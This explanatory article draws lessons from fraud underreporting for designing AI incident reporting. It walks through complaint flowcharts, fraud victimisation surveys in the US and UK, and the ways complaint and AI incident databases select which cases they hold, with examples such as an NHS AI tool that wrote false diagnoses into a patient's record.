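# What fraud underreporting teaches about designing AI incident reporting

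## How a harm becomes a report, in fraud and in AI

Fraud underreporting is the gap between the frauds that occur and those that victims report to the police, a regulator or a complaints service. Most victims tell no authority, so complaint counts are a poor guide to how much fraud there is. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now have the same difficulty, with a much shorter history to draw on. Public databases collect AI failures from the news, and laws in the European Union and California require some developers to report serious ones. The number of harms missing from both the databases and the developers' reports is largely unknown.

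An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm or nearly did. In both fields, a *report* is a record of a harm that someone has sent to an authority, a company or a database. The *reporting rate* is the share of harms of a given kind that people report, and *underreporting* is the gap between the harms that occur and those that people report.

### Two harms and where they ended up

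Leslie Fumega, a 78-year-old widow in Connecticut, answered a call on 24 May from a man posing as the local police chief. He passed her to a supposed FBI agent, who told her that her savings were in danger and that the government would store them for her. Over the next six weeks, she repeatedly withdrew cash, hid it between the pages of student notebooks and shipped them to California, according to *How a Connecticut Woman Lost $165,000 in an FBI Impersonation Scam*, from AARP, an American organisation for older people. During those weeks she saw nothing to report, because she believed her money was sitting in a locker in Ventura.

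On 6 July the caller asked for more money, and Fumega broke down on the phone to her daughters. The younger one rang the police at once. Fumega spent three hours that night giving a statement, and later reported the crime to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. She also complained about her bank to the state's Department of Banking, which found no violation of state banking law. The police case is on hold and her money is gone, but more than one agency has a record of her loss.

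The second harm was smaller and came to light in a stranger way. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He did not have diabetes and assumed the letter was a clerical error. At a blood test he happened to have booked for the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and opened his notes. When he requested his full record, he found an entry labelled as written by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for doctors' practices. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary listed chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and a set of drugs with doses. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

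A National Health Service (NHS) representative called this a one-off human error and said a member of staff had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. Nolan mentions no report to a regulator or incident database. The public knows of the case because the patient talked to a journalist.

### The complaint flowchart

Raval, an economist at the FTC, drew the fraud victim's path as a flowchart in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (2019). The flowchart starts when a company tries to defraud a consumer, and most of the later steps are yes-or-no decisions.

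The consumer must first realise what has happened, and those who don't will not complain to anybody. Some people never check their bank statements, or see a payment and fail to notice that they got nothing for it. Others buy what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Examples are a fake psychic's reading and a useless herbal supplement that the buyer credits with a recovery that would have come anyway. Members of a pyramid scheme may blame their own lack of ability for losses that the scheme's structure made almost certain.

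A consumer who does realise looks for ways to get redress and decides whether to complain to the company. If the company puts things right, no authority hears of the problem, so a dishonest firm that quickly refunds its angriest customers will look more honest in official records than it is. Consumers who get no redress, or who skipped the company, then decide whether to complain to a government agency or to a Better Business Bureau, one of the private bodies that take complaints about American firms. Some do not know where to go, and some think it is not worth the time. Raval adds that much of the benefit of complaining goes to other consumers, so people with little trust in society or its institutions have less reason to do it.

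Complainants can get very little in return. Jamaica Gleaner's *Scams in the US are at a record high* (2026), which carries an investigation by the Associated Press and FRONTLINE, follows Chris Scott, an Arizona casino dealer who lost $400,000 to a man on a dating site. Scott went to the local FBI office four times and learned there that his only option was to file a complaint online. He filed one and did not even get an acknowledgement. AARP warns in its guide to reporting scams that federal agencies generally do not follow up on individual reports, though they use them to spot patterns.

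Fumega's case fits the flowchart with one adjustment. She spent six weeks at the first decision point and then moved fast. The adjustment is needed because an impostor has no customer service department, and the closest thing to a company in her case was the bank that had handed over the cash.

### Six filters for AI incidents

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an AI harm and an entry in a public database. The table pairs each filter with its nearest equivalent in Raval's account of fraud.

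| Filter | What has to happen for an AI incident | Nearest equivalent for a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can detect it | The consumer realises that something is wrong |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | No separate step; recognising the fraud is enough |
| Recording | Someone creates a record, and it survives | No separate step; the complaint can serve as the record |
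| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | The consumer complains to an authority |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | The agency contributes the complaint to a shared database |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definitions | The FTC takes only complaints of national interest from the Better Business Bureaus |

The two schemes match at detection and from disclosure onwards, but AI adds a step, attribution. Fraud has a version of this problem, as the pyramid scheme shows, but a fraud victim who knows that someone cheated them knows enough to complain. The London patient needed to learn both that his record was wrong and that software had written it. He learned the second only because the entry carried a label and he asked to see it. An NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not notice anything wrong.

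A harm can also be recorded in one count but missed in another. The FBI's online crime centre received more than a million complaints in 2025, and 22,364 of them, about 2 per cent, carried an AI-related descriptor, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. The bureau said this figure could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. For example, someone who sends money after hearing a cloned voice, and never suspects a clone, will file an ordinary fraud complaint that is left out of the AI count.

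Even people who know what happened can disagree about what caused it. The NHS representative blamed the person who saved the wrong version. The NHS employee who spoke to Nolan replied, in effect, that such slips are bound to happen when a system produces wholly inaccurate summaries. Both accounts can be true, but whether the event counts as an AI incident depends on which one goes on the form.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 AI scribes, tools that write up medical consultations, are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device. A reporting system that accepts only medical-device faults would therefore exclude their errors, however serious. Annie, by contrast, was on the UK regulator's register as a low-risk device.

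Raval's flowchart also has an exit that the six filters lack, for victims whom the company satisfies. An AI developer that quietly fixes a fault and compensates the user similarly removes a likely complainant. But an AI incident can enter a database without any victim coming forward. One entry, OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), is based on the provincial auditor general's finding that most of the transcription tools approved for doctors produced inaccurate, incomplete or invented notes.

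### The files themselves

Consumer Sentinel is the main American *complaint database*, meaning a collection of reports that victims or organisations chose to send. It pools complaints from the FTC, other federal and state agencies and the Better Business Bureaus, and only law enforcement can search it. After exclusions, Raval's extract for 2014 to 2018 held 7.1 million complaints.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. It says it analyses them for new trends and refers related ones onwards. Donna Gregory, a retired unit chief there, told the Associated Press and FRONTLINE that the FBI can investigate only about 10 to 12 per cent of the cases it receives through IC3.

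In England, Wales and Northern Ireland the equivalent was Action Fraud, the national reporting centre for fraud and cybercrime, run by the City of London Police. Report Fraud has since replaced it.

The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI systems. Contributors submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors sort it into incidents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses language models to sort a news feed automatically. It separates incidents, which led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the first database, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in the second. Much of the sixfold difference in incidents comes from how the two are built, and neither number measures the total AI harm in the world.

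### Three numbers inside every count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how much people use AI systems, how often that use does harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for harm, such as people, transactions or conversations. The *harm rate* is the number of harms per unit of exposure. Then

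**reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate**

By definition, exposure times harms per unit of exposure is the number of harms, and that number times the share people report is the number of reports. Raval uses the same relation with exposure divided out, so complaints per head combine the rate at which people become victims with how likely victims are to complain.

Suppose 100,000 people use an AI tool in a year, it harms 1 in 100 of them, and 5 per cent of those harmed make a report. The regulator receives 50 reports that year and 100 the next. Each of the lower rows in this table shows a way the number of reports could have doubled.

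| | Users | Harm rate | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 50 |
| Twice as many users | 200,000 | 1% | 5% | 100 |
| A tool twice as harmful | 100,000 | 2% | 5% | 100 |
| Victims twice as ready to report | 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| Three times the users, a safer tool | 300,000 | 0.67% | 5% | 100 |

In the last row, the tool has become a third safer per user, yet the number of reports has doubled. A flat count can be just as misleading. If use doubles while the reporting rate halves, the regulator again receives 50 reports, even though twice as many people have been harmed.

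Real totals have the same ambiguity. The losses that Americans reported to the FTC rose 25 per cent in 2025, to $15.9 billion. More attempts, more persuasive scams or a greater willingness to report could each have contributed. Because the total measures money, a larger average loss per reported case could have contributed too. Separating these factors requires measuring at least some of them independently of the reports, so researchers run *victimisation surveys*, which ask a sample of the public what happened to them, whether or not they reported it.

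The identity also assumes that one harm produces at most one report, but one harm often produces several. Brian Glick, another victim in the Jamaica Gleaner article, lost $575,000 and reported it to the FBI, the federal securities regulator, New York's attorney general and a hotline for elder abuse, and filed complaints on two websites. Adding up those agencies' files without matching names would count his loss several times. AI databases often err in the other direction, by grouping several harms into one entry. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 827*, about invented passages in medical transcripts made with OpenAI's Whisper, covers an unknown number of patients.

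### How the losses multiply

A harm is reported only if it passes every filter, so the reporting rate is the share of harms that pass the first filter, times the share of those that pass the second, and so on. If 1,000 harms meet four filters, each of which lets through half of what reaches it, 500 remain after the first, then 250, then 125, then about 62. Roughly 6 per cent of the harms are reported, although no single filter looks especially severe. With six such filters, the figure is 1.6 per cent.

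Each share has to be calculated from only the cases that passed the previous filter. Harms that are easy to notice are often easy to document too, so multiplying averages taken over all harms would underestimate the reporting rate.

The overall reporting rate doesn't show where reports are lost. If three filters each pass 90 per cent of cases and a fourth passes 10 per cent, about 7 per cent of cases get through. Four filters that each pass half let through about 6 per cent, but the remedy is very different. In the first case, perfecting the three good filters would raise the total only to 10 per cent, while getting the weak one to pass half would raise it to 36 per cent. Similarly, a simpler complaint form does little for people who never learn that an AI system was involved.

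Multiplying the pass rates also magnifies differences between kinds of harm. If one kind passes each of four filters 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, then 13 per cent of the first and 2.6 per cent of the second reach the file, a ratio of about five to one. This is *selection bias*, the distortion that arises when reported cases differ systematically from unreported ones, and Mengesha and colleagues expect it to be strong for AI. They argue that a chatbot whose shocking output goes viral in the United States is very likely to enter a database, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may run for years and be replaced without anyone identifying the pattern.

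## Surveys: how much fraud and AI harm goes unreported

A victimisation survey avoids most of the filters, but it still misses victims who don't notice the harm, forget it or won't tell an interviewer.

### From a sample to a national figure

In late 2017 the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the statistical arm of the US Justice Department, added questions about fraud to the end of its regular crime survey, which covers a representative sample of American households. About 51,200 adults answered the fraud questions (Morgan, 2021, *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*).

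Interviewers began with screening questions about particular experiences, such as paying for a product that never arrived or turned out to be a scam. They asked people who said yes whether they had got all their money back without filing a claim or taking legal action, and those who had did not count as victims. The rest answered detailed questions about what they lost and whom they told. All the questions covered the 12 months before the interview, the survey's recall period. A longer period would catch more frauds but rely on older memories.

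Statisticians then give each respondent a weight, which is the number of people in the population that the respondent represents. They adjust the weights so that groups who answer less often still count in proportion to their size. With about 244 million adults in the country, the average respondent represented nearly 4,800 people. Morgan's estimate of 3.0 million victims, or 1.25 per cent of adults, therefore rests on roughly 640 interviews. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.13 to 1.36 per cent. It accounts for chance in choosing the sample, but not for people who misunderstood a question, forgot a fraud or chose not to mention it.

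The same interviews also measure the reporting rate, because victims say whether they told the police or anyone else. In this survey, 14 per cent of victims had told the police.

### Whom victims tell

The FTC surveyed consumers about fraud in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, analysed all three surveys and found that victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45 per cent of cases. That share was stable over time. Most complaints went to a business. Thirty per cent of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer, and about 12 per cent to a bank, card company or other payment provider. Fewer than 3 per cent complained to a government body. Including the Better Business Bureaus, 4.8 per cent complained to an organisation whose files a policymaker might consult.

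Reporting rates vary widely by type of fraud. Anderson found that 61 per cent of people billed for something they hadn't agreed to buy complained to someone, against fewer than 20 per cent of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair. Around 20 per cent of debt-relief victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, while fewer than 1 per cent of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. If the two frauds had equal numbers of victims, official files would hold at least 20 debt-relief complaints for each one about weight loss, and a regulator that set its priorities by complaint counts would largely overlook weight-loss fraud.

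The BJS survey gives much higher reporting rates. Its last figure in the table comes from *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023), a review the bureau commissioned.

| Whom victims told | FTC surveys (Anderson) | BJS survey (Morgan; last row Langton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The company or seller | 30% | 42% |
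| A bank, card company or other payment provider | 12% | 31% |
| The police | 1.5%, including local consumer agencies | 14% |
| Any of the main authorities or a Better Business Bureau | 4.8% | 21% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each survey defines fraud. The FTC's 2011 survey counted 10.8 per cent of adults as victims, almost nine times the BJS figure for 2017. The BJS questions leave out people who easily got their money back, and the remaining victims have more reason to go to the police.

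A rough calculation supports this explanation. On the FTC figures, about 108 in 1,000 adults were victims and 4.8 per cent of them told an authority or a bureau, or about 5 people. On the BJS figures, 12.5 in 1,000 were victims and 21 per cent of them told one, or between 2 and 3 people. The FTC figures therefore give about nine times as many victims but only about twice as many people who reported. The years don't match exactly, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that a broad definition of harm mostly adds people who never report, and that a reporting rate is hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

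The reporting rate also depends on whether it counts people or money. Morgan found that victims who reported to the police had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for those who did not. The 14 per cent who reported accounted for about 45 per cent of the money lost.

### England and Wales, where the two counts moved apart

The Crime Survey for England and Wales is a face-to-face survey of people aged 16 and over, published by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). For the year ending March 2025, ONS estimated 4.2 million frauds, 31 per cent more than a year earlier and the most since comparable estimates began in the year ending March 2017. Over the same year, offences recorded by Action Fraud fell 4 per cent to 299,046, so anyone relying on those figures alone would have concluded that fraud was falling slightly.

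Recorded offences were about 7 per cent of the survey estimate. The previous year, they were closer to 10 per cent. A change in the mix of frauds does not seem to explain the drop, since bank and card fraud made up a little under three-fifths of the survey total in both years.

People often treat the ratio of recorded frauds to estimated frauds as the reporting rate, but victims' survey answers give a figure twice as high. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* cites an ONS estimate that one in seven frauds was reported to Action Fraud or the police in the year ending September 2024. At that rate, 4.2 million frauds would lead to 600,000 reports, about double the number Action Fraud recorded.

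Part of the gap comes from definitions. The one-in-seven figure includes frauds that victims reported to their local police, who should pass them to Action Fraud but, the regulator notes, do not always do so. A victim may also count a phone call as a report even if it was never recorded as an offence. But Action Fraud's total includes frauds against businesses, which a household survey leaves out, so the ratio for individuals alone must be lower than 7 per cent, which widens the gap.

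The two counts also cover different periods. The survey estimate for the year ending March 2025 comes from interviews held during that year, about crimes as far back as April 2023. On average, its frauds happened about six months before the reports in the Action Fraud total. Fraud was rising, so a survey estimate for the same months would probably have been higher and the ratio lower. Timing therefore cannot explain why the ratio is so far below one in seven.

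Memory may explain some of the rest. People can misplace an event in time or misremember whom they called, and someone who spoke only to their bank's fraud team may believe they reported the crime. In American data, survey answers can differ widely from the number of complaints on file. The BJS survey estimated that about 169,000 fraud victims had complained to a Better Business Bureau, but the bureaus' ScamTracker database held about 31,000 reports for 2017. The survey also estimated that 58,000 people had reported to IC3, the FBI's online crime centre, which had about 231,000 complaints on file. Langton and colleagues point out that ScamTracker may not hold every complaint to the bureaus, and that complaint files include attempted frauds and repeat reports from the same person. The IC3 estimate also rests on only about a dozen respondents.

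The estimated reporting rate depends most on which frauds are in the denominator. Of the 4.2 million frauds that ONS estimated, about 3 million involved a loss, and in 2.1 million of those the victim was fully refunded. Action Fraud's 299,046 offences equal 7 per cent of all frauds, 10 per cent of those with a loss and about a third of the roughly 900,000 in which the victim was not fully refunded. The true reporting rate for that last group is at most a third, because Action Fraud's total also includes reports from businesses and fully refunded victims. Still, the 93 per cent of frauds said to go unreported include many in which the bank had already refunded the victim.

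The counts moved in the same direction again in 2026. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) estimated that there were 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year ending March 2026, with 3.8 million victims, or 7.8 per cent of people aged 16 and over. In its October release, ONS again estimated 4.5 million incidents for the year ending June 2026, while direct reports to the national service rose 15 per cent to 348,944.

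| Year ending | Survey estimate | Offences reported directly to the national service | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 3.2 million | about 310,000 | 9.7% |
| March 2025 | 4.2 million | 299,046 | 7.1% |
| June 2025 | 4.1 million | about 303,000 | 7.4% |
| June 2026 | 4.5 million | 348,944 | 7.8% |

The approximate entries are calculated from ONS's percentage changes. The rise in the last row is hard to interpret because Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, and ONS attributes some of the increase to the new system.

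Survey estimates are also uncertain. The increase from 4.2 to 4.5 million frauds between the years ending March 2025 and March 2026 was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to sampling variation. ONS also gives a provisional response rate of only 48 per cent for the year ending March 2026.

### False alarms

BJS expected about 12 per cent of respondents to its survey to be victims of fraud, but the survey found only 1.2 per cent. Langton and colleagues compared this rate with those from 14 other sources, which ranged from below 0.1 per cent to 21 per cent. They could not determine how much of the shortfall came from errors in the BJS survey and how much from inflated figures elsewhere.

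They did find good reasons to doubt the high figures. When researchers tested early versions of the BJS questions on volunteers, many people said yes because of ordinary disappointments, such as legitimate investments that had lost money, loans that friends had spent on something else, and fast food that did not look like its picture. The researchers rewrote the questions until such answers became less common. Other surveys may not have been written as carefully. The FTC survey, for example, asked whether people had paid for a business opportunity and made less than half as much as they had been led to expect. Someone who bought an honest franchise and ran it badly could therefore be counted as a fraud victim.

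Survey estimates of fraud depend on what counts as fraud. Data from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) gave between 1.9 and 3.9 million victims, depending on how much evidence of fraud the bureau required. BJS also counts the misuse of a stolen card as identity theft and measures it separately, while the survey in England and Wales counts it as fraud. When Langton and colleagues removed such cases from a 2017 estimate for England and Wales, the share of victims fell from 6.4 to 1.5 per cent, close to the US figure of 1.25 per cent. Most of the difference between the two surveys' results therefore came from what they counted.

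### Known victims who say no

The opposite error is harder to find, because finding it requires a list of people known to have been defrauded. The US Postal Inspection Service has such lists because its inspectors intercept envelopes on their way to scammers, note the return addresses and send the money back. For *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (2024), DeLiema, Gao and colleagues wrote to 4,081 of these addresses in 2023 and received 934 completed questionnaires. They analysed 823 respondents aged 60 or over, of whom 36 per cent reported none of five types of fraud in the previous year.

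That result may overstate denial. The researchers had addresses but no names, so the person who filled in the form may not have been the one who posted the money. Most of the addresses came from mail inspectors intercepted between July 2021 and January 2023, and some of those payments must have fallen outside the 12 months the questionnaire covered. The result may also understate denial, because more than three-quarters of the households never replied, and people who do not believe or do not want to admit that they were cheated had little reason to. *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* (Beals, 2014) cites older studies that also found denial among known victims. For some types of fraud, up to 70 per cent did not identify themselves as victims when asked.

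Beals also tested whether the context of a survey changes the answers. In an online panel, 3,000 American adults all answered the same questions about fraud. A random third saw the title "Crime and Fraud in the United States" and first answered six questions about crimes such as robbery and assault. Another third saw a survey about consumer buying, with six questions about shopping, and the rest saw a survey about fraud alone.

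In the crime version of the survey, 24 per cent of respondents said they had experienced a fraud in the past year, compared with 28 per cent in the fraud-only version. The consumer version, at 27 per cent, made no significant difference. The gap was wider for investment fraud, at 8 per cent in the crime version and 14 per cent in the fraud-only version. Beals suggests that questions about burglary and assault led people to count only the most serious cases as fraud.

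The survey version affected some groups much more than others. Among people aged 65 and over, the estimated chance of reporting a fraud was 12 per cent in the crime version and 22 per cent in the fraud-only version, while those aged 35 to 64 showed no difference. Black respondents showed the opposite pattern, at 33 per cent in the crime version and 26 per cent in the fraud-only version. *How Does Survey Context Impact Self-reported Fraud Victimization?* (Beals, Carr and colleagues, 2017), the journal article from the same experiment, reports the largest effect among older women. A survey's title could therefore partly create an apparent gap between age groups or races.

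The panel was not a random sample of the population, and the experiment cannot show which version was most accurate. It is still relevant to the BJS result, because the bureau asked its fraud questions at the end of a long interview about crime. But the fall from 28 to 24 per cent is about a seventh, which could explain only a small part of a tenfold shortfall.

Denials and false alarms push the estimated reporting rate in opposite directions. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 adults were defrauded and 20 of them went to the police, so the true reporting rate is 20 per cent. If only 60 of the 100 victims admit the fraud to an interviewer, including all 20 who reported it, the survey gives a rate of 33 per cent. If 2 per cent of the other 9,900 people also mistakenly say they were defrauded, that adds 198 false victims, none of whom went to the police, and the rate drops to 8 per cent. More than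 three-quarters of the "victims" in this survey were never defrauded. The same rate of false alarms would distort the estimate even more if the harm were rarer.

### Frauds that a sample cannot catch

Screening questions can reach people who don't consider themselves victims. In the BJS survey, about a quarter of those who met the definition of a victim answered no when asked whether they thought they had been a victim of fraud. But the questions still miss people who never discover or suspect the fraud. For example, the charity question asks about donations to a cause that "later turned out to be fake" or that the donor later suspected was fake, so someone who gave to a fake charity and never suspected it would truthfully answer no.

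Surveys measure the reporting rate only among harms that people noticed. If 14 per cent of recognised frauds reach the police but victims recognise only half of all frauds, the true reporting rate is 7 per cent. No household survey can measure the share of frauds that go unrecognised, because those victims do not know they were defrauded.

Surveys can also miss very large losses because so few people suffer them. The BJS estimate of 36,010 victims of investment fraud rests on ten or fewer respondents, and Morgan marks it as one to treat with caution. Suppose one adult in 100,000 loses $500,000 to fraud in a year. That is about 2,400 people and $1.2 billion, more than a third of the $3.2 billion in total losses that the survey found. A random sample of 51,200 adults would include none of these people about 60 per cent of the time. If it included one, that respondent would represent nearly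 4,800 others and add about $2.4 billion to the estimated national total, twice the true amount. BJS also caps the largest amounts in its data to protect respondents' privacy, which lowers the total.

The survey in England and Wales excludes people living in care homes, student halls and prisons, as well as tourists and anyone under 16. Leaving out care homes is a serious gap when measuring fraud against older people.

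### Asking people about harm from AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed about 3,500 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). About two-thirds said they had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times, most commonly false information, financial fraud and deepfakes.

Far more people may encounter a harm than suffer from it, as fraud research shows. In a 2013 AARP survey that Langton and colleagues examined, 67 per cent of respondents had received a fraudulent offer, 6.8 per cent had responded to one and about 2 per cent had lost money. If AI harms followed a similar pattern, far fewer than the two-thirds who encountered them in the British survey would have lost money, health or reputation. The answers about encounters don't show how many did. To calculate a reporting rate, the survey would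 also need to ask respondents what they lost and whom they told.

The fraud surveys also suggest how to word questions about AI harm. "Have you been harmed by AI?" leaves respondents to decide what counts as harm and what counts as AI, and would probably draw minor complaints like the disappointing fast food reported in fraud surveys. A better screening question describes an event, such as whether anyone has shared a fake image of the respondent in the past 12 months. Researchers should also test the effect of the survey's title, since people might answer a survey about the dangers of AI differently from one about using the internet.

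Good wording helps only where people can see what happened to them and can tell that an AI system was involved.

| Harm | Can the respondent notice it? | Can the respondent tell that AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's bad advice, which the respondent followed | Often, if the damage comes soon | Yes |
| A fake sexual image of the respondent | Once someone shows it to them | Often |
| Money sent after a call in a cloned voice | Usually, in time | Only if they suspect a clone |
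| A false diagnosis that an AI tool added to a medical record | Only if someone checks the record | Only if the record says so |
| A loan refused by a model that penalises certain postcodes | They see the refusal but not the unfairness | Rarely |

Surveys should work well for the first two rows. They would undercount cloned voices, as complaint files do. People can also make the opposite mistake of blaming software for a human clerk's decision, so the count could be too high or too low.

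Sample size is a further obstacle. If the true reporting rate for some AI harm is 5 per cent, a regulator who wants to estimate it to within 2 percentage points needs a simple random sample of about 460 victims. If the harm affects 1 per cent of adults a year, finding that many victims takes about 46,000 interviews, nearly as many as BJS carried out. A survey of 3,500 people would find about 35 victims, of whom one or two would have reported anything. For a harm that affects one person in 10,000, the same survey would most likely find no victims.

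The last two rows of the table need evidence other than the victim's memory. Survey respondents can report that a lender turned them down, but only the lender's records or a test with matched applications can show whether a model made the decision and whether it treated some postcodes worse. Auditors can also compare a sample of AI-written medical notes with recordings of the consultations and count the errors, including errors the patients don't know about.

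## Complaint and incident databases: which cases get in

A complaint database can hold far more cases than any survey finds, but the mix of cases depends on who contributes them.

### Who fills Consumer Sentinel

Three contributors supplied more than three-quarters of the 7.1 million complaints that Raval studied. The FTC collected 35.6 per cent, the Better Business Bureaus 27.6 per cent and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that oversees lenders, 14.5 per cent. Banks, debt collection, credit bureaus and credit cards account for 94 per cent of the CFPB's complaints, but only about 19 per cent of the Better Business Bureaus' and about 2 per cent of the FTC's. If the CFPB stopped contributing, Sentinel would lose about two-thirds of its complaints on those subjects, and trouble with banks would appear far less common.

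Raval also asked which communities the complaints come from. He matched complainants' zip codes with census data for 28,604 areas, then estimated how complaints per head vary with one feature of an area, holding income, age, education and other features constant. The results describe neighbourhoods, not individual complainants.

| Type of area | All of Sentinel | FTC | Better Business Bureaus | CFPB |
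|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the residents are Black, compared with none | +22% | +2% | +31% | +105% |
| Half the residents are Hispanic, compared with none | −9% | +4% | −17% | +36% |
| 60% of adults have a degree, compared with none | +38% | +33% | +49% | +135% |
| Median age is 50, compared with 25 | +26% | +32% | +13% | +39% |

Half-Black areas appear to complain about as often as areas with no Black residents in the FTC's file, but twice as often in the CFPB's. Whether Hispanic areas appear to complain more or less often also depends on the file. Such differences between databases may explain why two earlier studies cited by Raval reached opposite conclusions about age, income, education and ethnicity. One used mortgage complaints to the CFPB, and the other used complaints to the Better Business Bureau in Wisconsin.

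The CFPB might look different because it deals with finance, so Raval compared the three organisations on financial complaints alone. The link with race became much stronger at the FTC and the Better Business Bureaus, so subject matter explains part of the CFPB's difference on race, but it explains none of the difference on education. Areas full of graduates complained to the CFPB about finance at 3.6 times the rate of areas with no graduates, while the rates at the other two organisations were almost equal. Raval suggests that the CFPB's newness and the attention it attracted may have played a part.

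Complaints per head depend on both how often people are victimised and how readily they complain, so none of these rates shows where fraud is most common. Raval tried to separate the two by adjusting fraud complaints with reporting rates from nine enforcement cases in which company records identified the victims. Before the adjustment, an entirely Hispanic area had 47 per cent fewer fraud complaints per head than an area with no Hispanic residents. After it, the entirely Hispanic area's estimated rate of victimisation was 6 per cent higher. For an entirely Black area, the difference went from 7 per cent higher to 161 per cent higher.

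The adjustment assumes that nine cases are representative of fraud in general, and Raval warns readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Even so, a regulator that sent its investigators wherever complaints were most frequent could easily neglect Hispanic neighbourhoods. The FTC's 2016 plan for combating fraud in Black and Latino communities at least included a pilot programme of visits to areas with low complaint rates.

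### When the recording rules change

The flow of cases into a database can also change over time. In England and Wales, recorded fraud comes from the public reporting service and from two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, which pass on cases from their member organisations. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud as the public reporting service on 4 December 2025, and the Home Office and ONS let the police suspend their supply of fraud data during the move.

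All three sources grew in the year ending June 2026, according to ONS. The earlier year's figures in this table are calculated from the percentage changes.

| Source | Year ending June 2025 | Year ending June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from the public | about 303,000 | 348,944 | +15% |
| Cifas | about 376,000 | 405,990 | +8% |
| UK Finance | about 560,000 | about 1 million | +79% |

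Added together, the three show a rise of about 42 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the crime survey. About 85 per cent of the increase came from UK Finance, and ONS attributes that mainly to UK Finance's greater engagement with its members. Before the change, in the year ending March 2025, UK Finance's reports had fallen by 2 per cent.

The new service also changed which cases enter the figures. Cifas now shares every report that could amount to a crime, and Report Fraud records those that meet the Home Office's counting rules. ONS warns that year-to-year changes in the figures may therefore reflect changes in recording as well as in crime.

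A break of this kind can distort more than one annual comparison. Suppose the public reported as much fraud as before, but the new system recorded more of those reports as offences. Report Fraud ran for about 57 per cent of the year ending June 2026. To raise the whole year's total by 15 per cent, it would have had to record offences at a rate about 26 per cent higher than Action Fraud's. The next year, with the new system running throughout, the total would rise by about another 10 per cent, even though neither fraud nor the public's behaviour had changed. The new system's real effect is probably smaller, since the survey suggests that fraud did rise. Statisticians could measure the break directly by counting one sample of reports under both the old and new rules.

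### Thirteen agencies and no shared definition

The United States has no single data series on scams. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that at least 13 agencies work against scams, that eight of them take complaints from consumers and that they share no definition of a scam. The government also has no single estimate of how many scams occur or how much they cost. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan 2026), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, repeated these findings and reported that little had changed.

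Complaint forms are one reason scams are hard to count. IC3's form has no box for a scam, so FBI analysts work out the type of crime from the victim's account. At GAO's request, the FBI estimated that IC3 had received about 589,000 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion. The CFPB estimated that it had received 3,210 complaints about possible scams on payment apps, but it had no figure for losses because it does not require consumers to report them. Adding the agencies' totals together would count some complaints twice, because the FBI is one of Sentinel's 46 contributors.

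GAO asked the FBI, the FTC and the CFPB to align their data collection, report how many scam complaints each receives, agree on a definition and produce one national estimate that allows for unreported scams. The FBI accepted the first two requests and rejected the other two. It argued that making estimates would divert resources from disrupting criminal networks, and that agencies with a statistical or consumer protection mandate were better placed to do it. It also said that agencies work under different statutes and that it cannot compel the others to adopt a common definition.

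GAO replied that it had asked for collaboration, not for an estimate by the FBI alone. The FBI's point about expertise is still fair, since estimating unreported fraud takes a survey and the FBI is an investigative body. Its legal objection is weaker, because an agency can keep the categories its statutes require and also record whether a case meets a common statistical definition.

The Federal Reserve defines a scam as the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain. The FTC objects that this definition does not match the wide range of conduct it polices, and says it has used "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably for decades. The CFPB is waiting to see what the FBI and the FTC do.

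### How AI databases find their cases

AI incident databases have even less control over which cases reach them, because they depend mostly on journalists. Each incident in the AI Incident Database is a set of press reports about the same event. Anyone can submit a case through a web form and needs only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred.

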